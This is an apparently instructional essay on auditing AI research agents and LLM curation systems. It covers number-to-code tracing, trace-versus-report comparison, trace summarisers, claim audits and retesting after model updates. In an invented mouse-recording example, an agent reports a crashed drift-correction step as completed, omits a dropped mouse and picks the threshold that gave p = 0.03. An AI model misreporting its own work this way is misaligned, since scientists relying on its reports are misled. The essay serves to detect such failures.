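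A successful rerun doesn't prove that the code used the data. A script that draws random numbers from a fixed seed will produce the same false result every time. To catch this, the tester can shuffle the treatment labels or swap in another recording and run the code again. If the reported effect stays exactly the same, the code isn't using the real data. Scanning the code also helps. *From FAIR to AWARE* describes a checker that stops an analysis when random numbers appear in place of model output, and reports that the checker has caught real cases.

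### Tracing each number to the code

Matching numbers to code by hand is slow, so it helps if the system records the links between them as it writes. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that does this. It takes an annotated dataset, proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the analysis code, and produces a paper.

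Before the language model writes the results section, data-to-paper attaches a unique label to every number in the tables and output files. The model has to link each number it writes to one of these labels, and a program checks that each link is present and matches. If the model needs a new value, such as an odds ratio calculated from a regression coefficient, it writes the formula and an explanation, and the program does the arithmetic. If a value is missing, the model has to write "[unknown]", which ends the run. In the finished paper, a reader can follow a number to the formula, then to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced it.

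This protects well against fabricated numbers but less well against misattributed ones. Suppose a table lists a firing rate of 6.2 spikes per second before a drug and 5.1 after it. A model could write "the rate after the drug was 6.2" and link the number correctly to its place in the table. The program would accept the link because it only compares the number with the label and doesn't interpret the sentence. Someone still has to check the words around each number against the row and column it came from.

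Correct numbers can also lead to wrong conclusions. Ifargan and colleagues had data-to-paper write ten papers on goals it chose itself, before they added links from numbers to code. The tables in all ten correctly represented the code's results, but two of the papers had serious errors. In one, the analysis was right but the conclusions went beyond its scope. In the other, the analysis was wrong. The links would have made the faulty analysis easier to find, but they would not have flagged either error.

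Errors were much more common when the task was complex. When Ifargan and colleagues asked for a comparison of many machine-learning models, 90% of the papers contained errors, compared with 10% to 20% when there were fewer models to compare. Even for the harder task, two or three one-sentence comments from a person during the run were enough to produce accurate papers. The system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the linking method doesn't depend on the model.

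Agents can also do some of the matching. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test of audit agents, which look for errors in other agents' work. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three research agents, including Kosmos, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. In one case, they changed the confusion rate between two rare classes from 43% to 34%. Four of the nine auditors missed the change because the true value was in a notebook's output, not in the main results table. An audit agent should therefore have to give the location of the matching value for every number it approves, and any number without a location should go to a person.

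References also need checking. The tester lists every paper cited in the report, then checks that the agent retrieved each one during the run and that it supports the statement citing it.

### Comparing the report with the execution trace

An invented study shows what number checks miss. An agent analyses recordings from 12 mice to find out whether a drug lowers the firing rate of neurons. Its report reads:

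> After drift correction and quality control, 412 units from 11 mice remained. The drug lowered their firing rate by 18% (Wilcoxon test, p = 0.03).

Every number in these two sentences matches the output of the code. The tester then goes through the trace, lists each decision or failure that could have affected the result, and looks for it in the report.

| In the trace | In the report |
|---|---|
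| Drift correction crashed, and the agent continued with uncorrected data | Described as completed |
| The agent dropped one mouse after its file failed to load | Only the number 11 |
| The agent tried SNR limits of 3, 4 and 5, which gave p = 0.21, 0.03 and 0.09, and kept 4 | Only "quality control" |
| The agent left the limit on ISI violations at the program's default | Missing |
| The agent used a Wilcoxon test | Reported |

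The report fully describes one of the five items, so its coverage of the decisions is 0.2. The tester should also check whether the steps in the report took place. The report lists three steps (drift correction, quality control and the test), and only two of them took place.

The choice of SNR limit is the most serious problem. If the drug had no effect and the three tests were independent, the chance that at least one would give p below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The three sets of units overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still above the 5% a reader would assume. A report that listed all three results would let readers see that the effect depends on the limit.

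A report needs to discuss only some of the decisions in a trace. To find out whether a decision is one of them, the tester changes it to a reasonable alternative and reruns the later steps. If a stricter limit on ISI violations leaves the 18% almost unchanged, a line in the methods section is enough. If the effect disappears, the report should state the choice of limit beside the result.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish agents that follow a fixed series of steps from agents that revise their plans as results come in. The tester can list most of the decisions in advance if the steps are fixed. If the agent revises its plan, the tester has to compile the list from the trace, which may contain thousands of entries for a long run.

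### Automatic summaries of a trace

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), by Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, presents a way to turn a long trace into a readable form. The pipeline first splits the user's goal into requirements, small conditions the agent must meet. At each step of the trace, a language model assesses whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as met and whether the trace contains evidence that it was. Each assessment must point to a specific entry in the trace, and ordinary code discards any with an invalid pointer.

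The code then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the agent proceeds as though a requirement were met but the trace contains no evidence for it, the pipeline labels this "ungrounded". If a tool has returned the evidence but the agent proceeds as though it hadn't, the label is "missed external evidence". These step-by-step entries form a structured report, and a language model writes a short narrative from that report alone.

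In the drug study, "correct the drift" would be a requirement, and the agent's move to the next step after the crash should be labelled "ungrounded". But the pipeline accepts as evidence both what a tool returned and what the agent itself wrote, including its reflections and its inputs to tools. If only the agent's own text supports a requirement, the pipeline labels it "self grounded" and treats it as consistent behaviour. An agent that wrote "drift corrected" after the crash might therefore pass. An audit of an analysis should accept only tool output as evidence that a step ran.

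The narrative comes from the structured report, so errors can arise in either one. A narrative can match the report and still misdescribe the run if the report is wrong. Vineis and colleagues therefore measured fidelity to the report and fidelity to the trace separately.

Vineis and colleagues collected 548 traces from agents that answered questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of the traces, an annotator built a structured report by hand. The researchers compared each of these reports with the pipeline's version and with one that the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote from the trace in a single attempt. The pipeline's versions reproduced 81.6% of the annotator's entries, and the single-attempt versions reproduced 6.1%.

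The second figure makes the single attempt look worse than it was, because any discrepancy in an entry counted as an error, even a wrong pointer to the evidence. Human raters judged 87% of the narratives based on those low-scoring reports to be at least partly faithful to the trace, compared with all 32 narratives from the full pipeline.

Narratives that the model wrote directly from the trace, without a structured report, did much worse. Raters judged 46% of them unfaithful to the trace, although they rated 73% positively for completeness. Readers could easily have mistaken these narratives for full accounts of what the agent did. For 99 of the 548 traces, the model failed to produce a direct narrative in 20 attempts, often because the trace was too long.

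Vineis and colleagues also tested a model judge that had the pipeline's structured report but not the trace. It caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people had rated unfaithful. The published agreement rate implies that it also flagged about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The judge is accurate enough for choosing which narratives to review. Like any model judge, it would need validating again on scientific traces.

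The human ratings cover only 12 questions, and answering a question is simpler than running a study. A question states most of what the agent has to find, but nobody can list all the requirements of an open-ended analysis beforehand. For example, the pipeline might not detect that a control experiment is missing if the user's goal never mentioned one.

### Linking conclusions to figures and tables

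A report's main conclusion usually depends on several figures together. *Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents this dependence as an argument graph. Figure panels and tables support evidence statements, which describe only what a reader can observe directly. These statements and background knowledge support intermediate claims, which support the conclusion.

For the drug study, the conclusion "the drug suppresses these neurons" would need one panel with the firing rates before and after the drug, another with the rates after an injection of salt water, and a table of the units from each mouse. If no panel shows the rates after salt water, the graph has a gap, and the data would support the claim that firing fell after the injection but not that the drug caused the fall.

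Li and colleagues started from 800 published papers. A language model drafted the graphs, and specialists tied each evidence statement to a region of a figure and checked the reasoning. The benchmark has 235 tasks, averaging nine figure panels each. Eight models received the figures and had to reach each paper's conclusion. Another model scored whether their answers were right and how much of the required evidence they stated.

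| Model | Correct conclusions | Required evidence stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9% | 59.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.5% | 61.5% |
| Average of all eight | 46.1% | 51.1% |

MiniMax-M3 stated the most evidence but reached fewer correct conclusions than GPT-5.5. On the easiest tasks, GPT-5.5 was right 96.8% of the time but stated 66.0% of the evidence. A correct conclusion is therefore only a weak sign that a report includes the support for it, and a report with thorough evidence can still be wrong.

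The score covers only the text of the answer, so a model may have used evidence that it didn't write down. The traces give a rough idea of how often this happens. Among runs where models used a tool to crop and enlarge parts of a figure, 62.1% enlarged at least one required region, but only 12.7% enlarged all of them. The models could still have read the other regions from the full figure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that each graph is only one plausible reconstruction of a paper's argument, so an answer could be well supported by evidence outside the graph.

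When Li and colleagues gave the models the correct evidence statements, average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.5%, but it reached only 54.8% on the hardest tasks. Models can therefore often draw wrong inferences from complete and correct evidence, so the tester has to check the inferences in a report separately. A specialist should draw the graph for the main conclusion before reading the agent's own argument, because a missing control is easy to overlook after reading a fluent explanation that doesn't mention it.

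### Auditing statements by type

Mitchener and colleagues audited 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. They sorted the statements into results of data analysis, facts from the literature, and interpretations that combined the two. Scientists marked each statement as supported or refuted. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts.

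| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

At 79.4% accuracy, a discovery with 25 claims would contain about five wrong ones. If the errors were independent, only about 0.3% of such discoveries would have no errors.

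The scientists who checked the data-analysis statements wrote their own code without access to Kosmos's. This can catch mistakes that rerunning Kosmos's code would repeat. In one case, Kosmos reported a strong negative correlation between a type of membrane fat and a molecule called carnosine. The scientist found only a weak correlation that was not statistically significant, apparently because Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

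The instructions did not require exact numbers to match, as long as the central idea held. The 85.5% therefore measures how often a finding held up in a fresh analysis. It gives little information about whether the numbers in the report matched Kosmos's own output. Checking that requires the tracing described above.

The 57.9% figure for interpretations probably overstates how often a reader can rely on one, because reviewers had to assume that the underlying findings were correct and judge only whether the interpretation followed from them. If an interpretation rests on a single finding that is right 85.5% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both are sound is 0.579 × 0.855, or about 50%.

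One refuted interpretation concerned mice whose body temperature had dropped. The share of a certain kind of fat in their brain membranes was 31.0%, compared with 30.0% in mice that stayed warm. Kosmos concluded that the membranes were remodelling to adapt to cold. The reviewer objected that the difference might be too small to matter and that untreated mice fell between the two groups. Reporting only the difference of one percentage point would have been justified. Mitchener and colleagues attribute such errors to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value, and note that it makes overly strong claims.

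The audit has weaknesses that a laboratory could avoid in its own audits. The developers ran it and chose the three reports, which they considered representative. When a reviewer was unsure because a statement was unclear, the developers clarified it or added information and asked again, so some statements passed in a better form than the one Kosmos wrote. The developers don't state how many reviewers judged each statement.

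In a laboratory's audit, the tester would split the report into claims, as they would for a single rationale, and label each claim by type before anyone checks them. The results for each type should stay separate, because a report with many simple numerical statements could score above 90% overall even if most of its interpretations were wrong. For each interpretation that fails, the reviewer should write the strongest version the evidence would support, so that the scientist can correct the report instead of just distrusting it.

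### What a complete trace leaves out

A complete trace records what ran, in what order and with what result, but it doesn't establish why the agent chose one option over another. In the drug study, the trace shows that the agent tried three SNR limits and kept 4, which gave p = 0.03. The agent may have kept it because of the p-value or because 4 is a common choice. A code comment saying "4 is the standard limit" may be unfaithful, like any other rationale.

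The tester can check this by returning the agent to the point of the choice and changing its input. In each of 30 runs, the tester randomly assigns the three p-values to the three limits, and the agent chooses again. If it picks the limit with the lowest p-value in 27 of the 30, it is choosing based on the p-value. If it picks 4 nearly every time, the comment was probably accurate. This test requires a saved copy of the agent's full input at that point, which is one more reason to freeze the whole run.

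Repeating an analysis doesn't test the choices built into it. Kosmos reported that a score based on ten proteins fell faster after a certain stage of Alzheimer's disease. Mitchener and colleagues had their analysis agent test this claim five times on the same data, and all five runs supported it. But the prompt listed the ten proteins, so every run started from the same selection. The agreement is good evidence that the calculation is right, but no evidence that another reasonable choice of ten proteins would have given the same pattern.

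A trace also leaves out the options that the agent never considered. In the drug study, the 412 units came from only 11 mice, and units from one mouse tend to behave alike, so a test that treats all the units as independent will give a p-value that is too small. If the agent never thought of averaging the units within each mouse, the tester won't find that option among the rejected alternatives in the trace. A specialist in the field should therefore list the main decisions and the sensible options for each before opening the trace, and then check which ones are missing from it.

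## Designing checkable explanations and deciding how far to rely on them

Testing a free-text rationale takes many reruns, and the result applies only to the kinds of data tested. Developers can avoid some of this work by designing the system so that each decision follows from something a scientist can inspect, such as a rule, a program or a series of recorded answers. The explanation for that part of the process is faithful by construction, because the scientist reads the same rule, program or answers that produced the decision. Other parts of the system usually stay opaque and still need the tests described earlier.

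### Thresholds and other stated rules

The simplest design applies stated thresholds in code, as SpikeAgent's code filter and the Allen Institute's default check do. If a unit fails, the program can calculate exactly what would have let it pass.

Even so, such a program can give a misleading reason. For example, a unit might have an ISI violation ratio of 0.7, where the limit is 0.5, and an amplitude cutoff of 0.15, where the limit is 0.1. If the program tests ISI violations first and stops at the first failure, it will report only the ISI violations. A neuroscientist who then raises that limit to 0.8 will expect to recover the unit, but it will still fail the amplitude cutoff test. The program should therefore run every test and print each value beside its limit. Someone still has to justify the limits and check the code that computed the metrics.

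The Cell Ontology uses non-numerical rules. Its editors record facts such as "follicle cells of the ovary do not exist in insects", and software turns each fact into logical statements. A reasoner, a program that derives consequences from such statements, then flags any edit that contradicts them. Editors can trace each contradiction back to the facts that caused it.

The conclusions still depend on which facts the editors chose. The ontology used to class endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as a type of epithelial cell. Tan and colleagues consider that view defensible, but most biologists treat the two as separate, so the editors separated them. The reasoner then automatically reclassified over 40 cell types. Its explanations were faithful before and after the change, even though some of its answers changed.

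### A flowchart with recorded answers

Many curation decisions require reading a paper and can't be made by applying a threshold. *GOFlowLLM* (Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the reading into yes/no questions and records every answer.

The system curates papers about microRNAs. These short RNA molecules silence genes by binding to messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy of a gene from which a cell makes a protein. Curators record such findings using the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do. The ontology has a general term for silencing by microRNA and two specific terms, one for when the microRNA blocks the making of the protein and one for when it destabilises the mRNA.

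Human curators already had a flowchart for choosing between these terms. At each question, GOFlowLLM loads the section of the paper most likely to contain the answer. One question is whether a reporter assay showed that the microRNA acts on the mRNA, and the prompt lists the kinds of assay that count. An open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B, writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and then answers yes or no. Constrained decoding blocks every other answer. The model also selects a passage from the paper as evidence, and the software guarantees that the passage is copied word for word.

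The final term follows from the recorded answers, so anyone with the flowchart can confirm that step. They cannot confirm how the model reached those answers, because the reasoning before each "yes" is an ordinary chain of thought, which may not have determined the answer. The quoted passage is real, but the model selects it in a separate step from a limited part of the text, so it may differ from whatever led the model to its answer. In most cases where curators found the evidence poor, the software had been unable to search the section with the best passage.

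Forcing a yes or no answer also hides uncertainty. Some papers mention a required experiment but report it fully only in the supplementary files, which GOFlowLLM can't read. A curator could open the files or leave the question unsettled, but the model must still answer yes or no. Letting it answer "cannot tell" and sending those papers to a person would avoid this.

Curators judged the suggested terms for 20 previously curated papers and 60 new ones.

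| Papers | Correct term |
|---|---|
| Used to develop the prompts | 5 of 5 |
| Curated since 2022 | 4 of 5 |
| Curated before 2022 | 9 of 10 |
| Not curated before | 52 of 60 |

Green and colleagues report 90% accuracy, based on the first three rows. But they adjusted the prompts until the system got the five development papers right. Without those papers, the accuracy is 13 of 15, or 87%, the same as for the new papers.

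GOFlowLLM's accuracy varied widely between terms, which the averages do not show. On the new papers, it was right in all 8 cases where it chose the general term and in 39 of 42 where it chose mRNA destabilisation, but in only 5 of 10 where it chose the term for blocking production of the protein.

It also found the complete and correct set of target genes in 15 of the 20 earlier papers (75%). In four of the five failures, it added genes that the paper mentioned but had not confirmed as targets. In the fifth, the right gene was missing from the list of options the software gave the model. Green and colleagues report 95% for targets in the new papers, but in their discussion they still put target accuracy at around 75%, and they don't explain the difference. They consider the targets the most critical part of this curation.

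A recorded flowchart also helps explain disagreements with older labels. GOFlowLLM reproduced the existing term for 34 of 42 papers curated since 2022, but for only 25 of 110 curated earlier. Green and colleagues attribute the gap to a guideline change in late 2021 that introduced a more specific term. The curators' sample supports this, since they judged 9 of 10 new terms for the older papers correct. Comparing the system only with the old labels would have counted terms that follow the current guidelines as errors.

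### Programs written by a language model

A language model can also write the rules, which ordinary code then applies. Armstrong, Dobbelaere and colleagues (2026) did this for chemical reactions in *Agentic generation of verifiable rules for deterministic, self-expanding reaction classification*. Chemists sort reactions into classes so that software can plan how to make a molecule from simpler ones. Each rule is a pattern that specifies which atoms and bonds change. A chemist can check any match by hand by applying the pattern to the starting materials and seeing whether it gives the recorded product.

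Language models first sorted reactions from US patents into named classes and added new classes where needed, increasing the number of classes from 68 to 14,073. A model then drafted general patterns for classes at the middle levels of the class hierarchy. Code tested each pattern on reactions from other classes and returned the false matches to the model, which revised the pattern. This produced 4,964 patterns.

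Several patterns can match the same reaction, so the program tries them in a fixed order and stops at the first match. Shuffling the order lowered accuracy among matched reactions from 90.1% to 70.5%. The explanation "This reaction matches pattern X" is therefore incomplete, because the label also depends on no earlier pattern matching. A report could make this clear by listing the other patterns that match.

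In the system's more accurate mode, a small, opaque neural network predicts the class, and the program then tries only that class's templates from a library of 44,449. This mode gave the right label for 97.9% of test reactions, compared with 85.9% for the general patterns in their fixed order. A match shows that the label fits the reaction, but not why the network chose that class. A tester could check how much the label depends on the network by running the whole library on a sample of reactions and counting how often a template from another class also matches.

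The 97.9% figure measures agreement with labels from Armstrong and colleagues' own language models, so it reflects consistency more than correctness. Armstrong and colleagues also had three chemists grade labels for 69 reactions from recent academic papers without knowing which system had produced each label. The chemists graded 90.1% of the labels correct and 4.3% wrong for the 47 reactions that the rules covered, compared with 66.7% correct and 16.7% wrong for the other 22, whose labels came directly from the language models. The gap is large, although the sample is small and the chemists agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of about 0.40).

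In a collection of 9,296 recent reactions, the system's rules alone labelled 64.0%. Sending the rest to the language models raised this to 95.3%, compared with 89.3% for NameRXN, a leading commercial classifier. But about a third of the labelled reactions then had no matching rule. A database that includes both kinds of label should mark which ones have a matching rule.

In EEG-SpikeAgent (July 2026), a language model writes programs that measure features of an EEG recording, and a classifier combines those features into a decision. The system detects epileptic spikes, which are brief discharges involving many neurons, unlike the single-neuron spikes in spike sorting. *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales* (2025) describes epileptic spikes as essential for diagnosing epilepsy and notes that existing detectors often mistake artefacts for them.

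Anyone can rerun the feature programs and get the same values. How well a reader can follow what happens to those values next depends on the classifier. If it adds up three weighted features, the reader can work out what each contributed. With hundreds of decision trees and 50 features, the reader has an exact list of inputs but no short account of how they led to the answer. A fluent summary of those features would need the same causal tests as any other rationale.

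The name that a language model gives a feature also needs checking, because it may not describe what the feature measures. A function called "sharpness" might respond mostly to the height of a wave. To check, a tester can run it on artificial waves that differ only in sharpness, and then on waves that differ only in height. These checks are worthwhile because general-purpose language models often write valid EEG code that makes little sense as neuroscience, according to *NeuroWeaver* (2026). *NeuroWeaver* limits its agent to data handling suited to EEG and to model designs from an established library. This should reduce the number of implausible programs, but a specialist still has to read the code to catch the rest.

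### Deciding from the trace without the article

Green and colleagues report that GOFlowLLM cut curation time from about 30 minutes per paper to between 5 and 10, which would save roughly 600 to 740 hours over the 1,785 new papers it annotated. They also say the reasoning trace was usually detailed enough for curators to decide without consulting the article. But they give no count, and elsewhere they say curators also considered the full text, so we don't know how many decisions curators made from the trace alone.

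Much of the saving probably comes from curators not reading the article, but this also removes an independent check. A curator who reads only the trace can notice a wrong step in the flowchart or a quotation that doesn't support the answer, but will find it much harder to notice an experiment that the model overlooked or misread.

GOFlowLLM's most common error was of this kind. It misattributed results from qRT-PCR, which measures how much of a particular RNA is present. The flowchart needs these results to establish whether the microRNA reduced the amount of mRNA. If a trace includes a drop in the target mRNA when the experiment measured some other RNA, the rest of the argument can still look sound.

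The curators' ratings confirm that wrong terms can come with good-looking reasoning. Of the 60 new papers, the curators approved the reasoning for 55 (92%) and the term for 52, and they judged the evidence adequate for 56. At least three of the eight wrong terms therefore came with approved reasoning, and at least four came with adequate evidence.

A curator could restore much of the check without reading every article. The flowchart shows which answer separated the two specific terms, so the curator could look up that one experiment in the paper. The curator could also read a random tenth of the articles in full before opening the trace. If a trace takes 7.5 minutes to review and reading an article takes another 30, the average rises only to

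7.5 + 0.1 × 30 = 10.5 minutes

plus the time for looking up the experiments.

### Over-reliance on fluent output

Less expert readers may be especially likely to accept wrong output. In *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2024), ontology editors evaluated definitions written by language models. They found the definitions acceptable but scored them below human-written ones. Those most confident in a subject were better at finding the flaws.

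Tan and colleagues make the stronger claim that people with less expertise are more likely to accept a generated definition at face value, even when it is wrong. This is a reasonable inference from such results, but confidence differs from expertise, and scoring a definition in a study differs from approving it for a database. The evaluators also judged definitions rather than explanations of decisions, so the study doesn't establish that adding an explanation makes people accept more errors.

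To test that, a laboratory has to compare people who receive an explanation with people who don't. It could collect labels known to be right or wrong, along with the system's rationales for them, and randomly assign curators to see the labels with or without the rationales. The wrong labels should be the system's real mistakes, because an invented mistake with a clumsy rationale would be too easy to catch. The table gives invented results.

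| | Label only | Label and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 30% | 50% |
| Correct decisions if 20% of labels are wrong | 82% | 86% |
| Correct decisions if 50% of labels are wrong | 77.5% | 72.5% |

When the system is fairly accurate, the rationales improve the curators' overall accuracy even though the curators accept many more of the wrong labels. If e is the share of labels that are wrong, the gain on right labels is 0.10 × (1 − e) and the loss on wrong ones is 0.20 × e, so the rationales lower overall accuracy once e exceeds one third. The laboratory should separately report how often curators accept wrong labels, because overall accuracy can improve even when that rate rises.

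### Matching reliance to the checks passed

How much error is tolerable depends on how the output is used. Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, explain that curated databases aim for error rates near zero because other data depend on them. About 1.2 million experimentally supported entries in the Gene Ontology support over a billion inferred ones, an average of more than 800 each. Gene Ontology policy therefore requires manual review of gene associations extracted by language models. Green and colleagues publish their extracted associations on the website of RNAcentral, an RNA database, with a label showing that a language model extracted them. Researchers can use them there to find papers, and a wrong entry does much less harm.

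The table gives one way to match a laboratory's use of a system to the checks the system has passed. The middle three rows build on one another.

| Checks passed | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| None | Trials in which a person makes every decision |
| The labels agree with a good reference | Use the labels with regular audits, but don't quote the rationales as reasons |
| The stated facts are accurate and the images affect the labels | Use the rationales to find the relevant evidence faster |
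| Editing the cited features changes the labels as stated, and specialists accept the reasoning | Describe those features in a paper as selection criteria, for the range of data tested |
| Code applies a stated rule to inputs that someone has checked | Give the rule as the reason for the decision |

The same system can warrant different levels of reliance for different decisions. Given the figures above, a curator might review GOFlowLLM's mRNA destabilisation terms by reading the trace and looking at the key experiment, but should read the article whenever the system assigns the term that was right only half the time.

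### Auditing accepted and rejected items

Once a system is in routine use, the laboratory audits it regularly to estimate its error rate. The laboratory draws items at random, and a specialist labels each one from the original data before seeing the system's label or rationale.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

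p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the specialist finds no errors in 300 items, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In a set of 10,000 items, that still allows for up to 100 errors.

| Errors found in 300 items | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

Stricter standards require much larger audits. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% requires checking 2,995 items and finding no errors. The GOFlowLLM review covered 60 new papers, so even a perfect result would not have ruled out an error rate of nearly 5%.

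These bounds assume that the specialist catches every error. If specialists catch only 70%, finding no errors in 300 items bounds the true error rate at about 1.4% (1.0% / 0.7). Auditors can measure the share that specialists catch by planting errors. An audit based on traces alone would probably catch fewer errors and give a weaker bound. The items should also come from many recordings or papers.

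Accepted and rejected items need separate audits. Suppose a spike sorter accepts 4,000 units and rejects 6,000, and a specialist checks 300 of each, finding no errors among the accepted units and 12 real neurons among the rejected ones. The accepted set probably contains fewer than 40 noise units, but the system has thrown away about 240 neurons (4% of 6,000). Pooling the two samples would give an error rate of 2% and hide where the errors are. The specialist should also look at what the 12 neurons have in common. If most of them fire slowly, the curation has biased the data against slow-firing neurons.

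Laboratories can easily forget rejected items because nobody works with them afterwards. GOFlowLLM started with 6,996 papers and annotated 1,785. Green and colleagues describe the other 5,211 as unsuitable for these terms, but they report no audit of them, so the number of suitable papers the system missed is unknown. If an audit of 300 of the rejected papers had found no suitable ones, it would have bounded the number missed at about 52.

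### Retesting after a change

A company can update a model without changing its name, as Google did before Stoppa and colleagues repeated their telescope experiment. In the repeat, accuracy was almost identical across five runs with the same set of examples, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the 2.8-point rise in accuracy since the original experiment, and the update is a much better explanation.

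Even an improvement can disrupt a study. Precision rose from 87.7% to 92.9% and recall from 98.7% to 99.2%. The number of candidates a model labels real is proportional to recall divided by precision, so on the same images it would fall by

1 − (0.992 / 0.929) / (0.987 / 0.877) ≈ 5%

An astronomer who counted new sources month by month could mistake the update for a change in the sky.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how individual labels changed. On about 3,200 candidates, the rise in accuracy means that errors fell from roughly 210 to 120. The update may have corrected 90 labels and introduced no new errors, or corrected 150 and introduced 60. The explanations may have changed too, but Stoppa and colleagues repeated only the classification tests, so their astronomers' ratings still apply to the older model. They advise researchers who use commercial models to plan to revalidate them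 periodically.

To detect changes in how the system labels data, a laboratory can set aside a few hundred items with reliable labels and never use them as examples in a prompt. It runs the system on these items at regular intervals and after any change to the model, prompt, examples or plots, then compares each item's new label with its previous one. If more labels change than when the system is rerun with nothing altered, the laboratory should also repeat the causal tests, because the new version may base its decisions on different features. Until it has done so, it should limit its use of the system to the level that the repeated checks support.

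Some designs need less retesting. GOFlowLLM runs on a model that the laboratory can store, so no company can update it unannounced. However, constrained decoding requires access to the model's token probabilities, so Green and colleagues couldn't use the strongest commercial models. Armstrong and colleagues' rules also stay the same when a company updates the language model that wrote them. But the laboratory should rerun the old reactions after adding a rule, because a new pattern near the start of the order can match reactions that a later pattern used to label.
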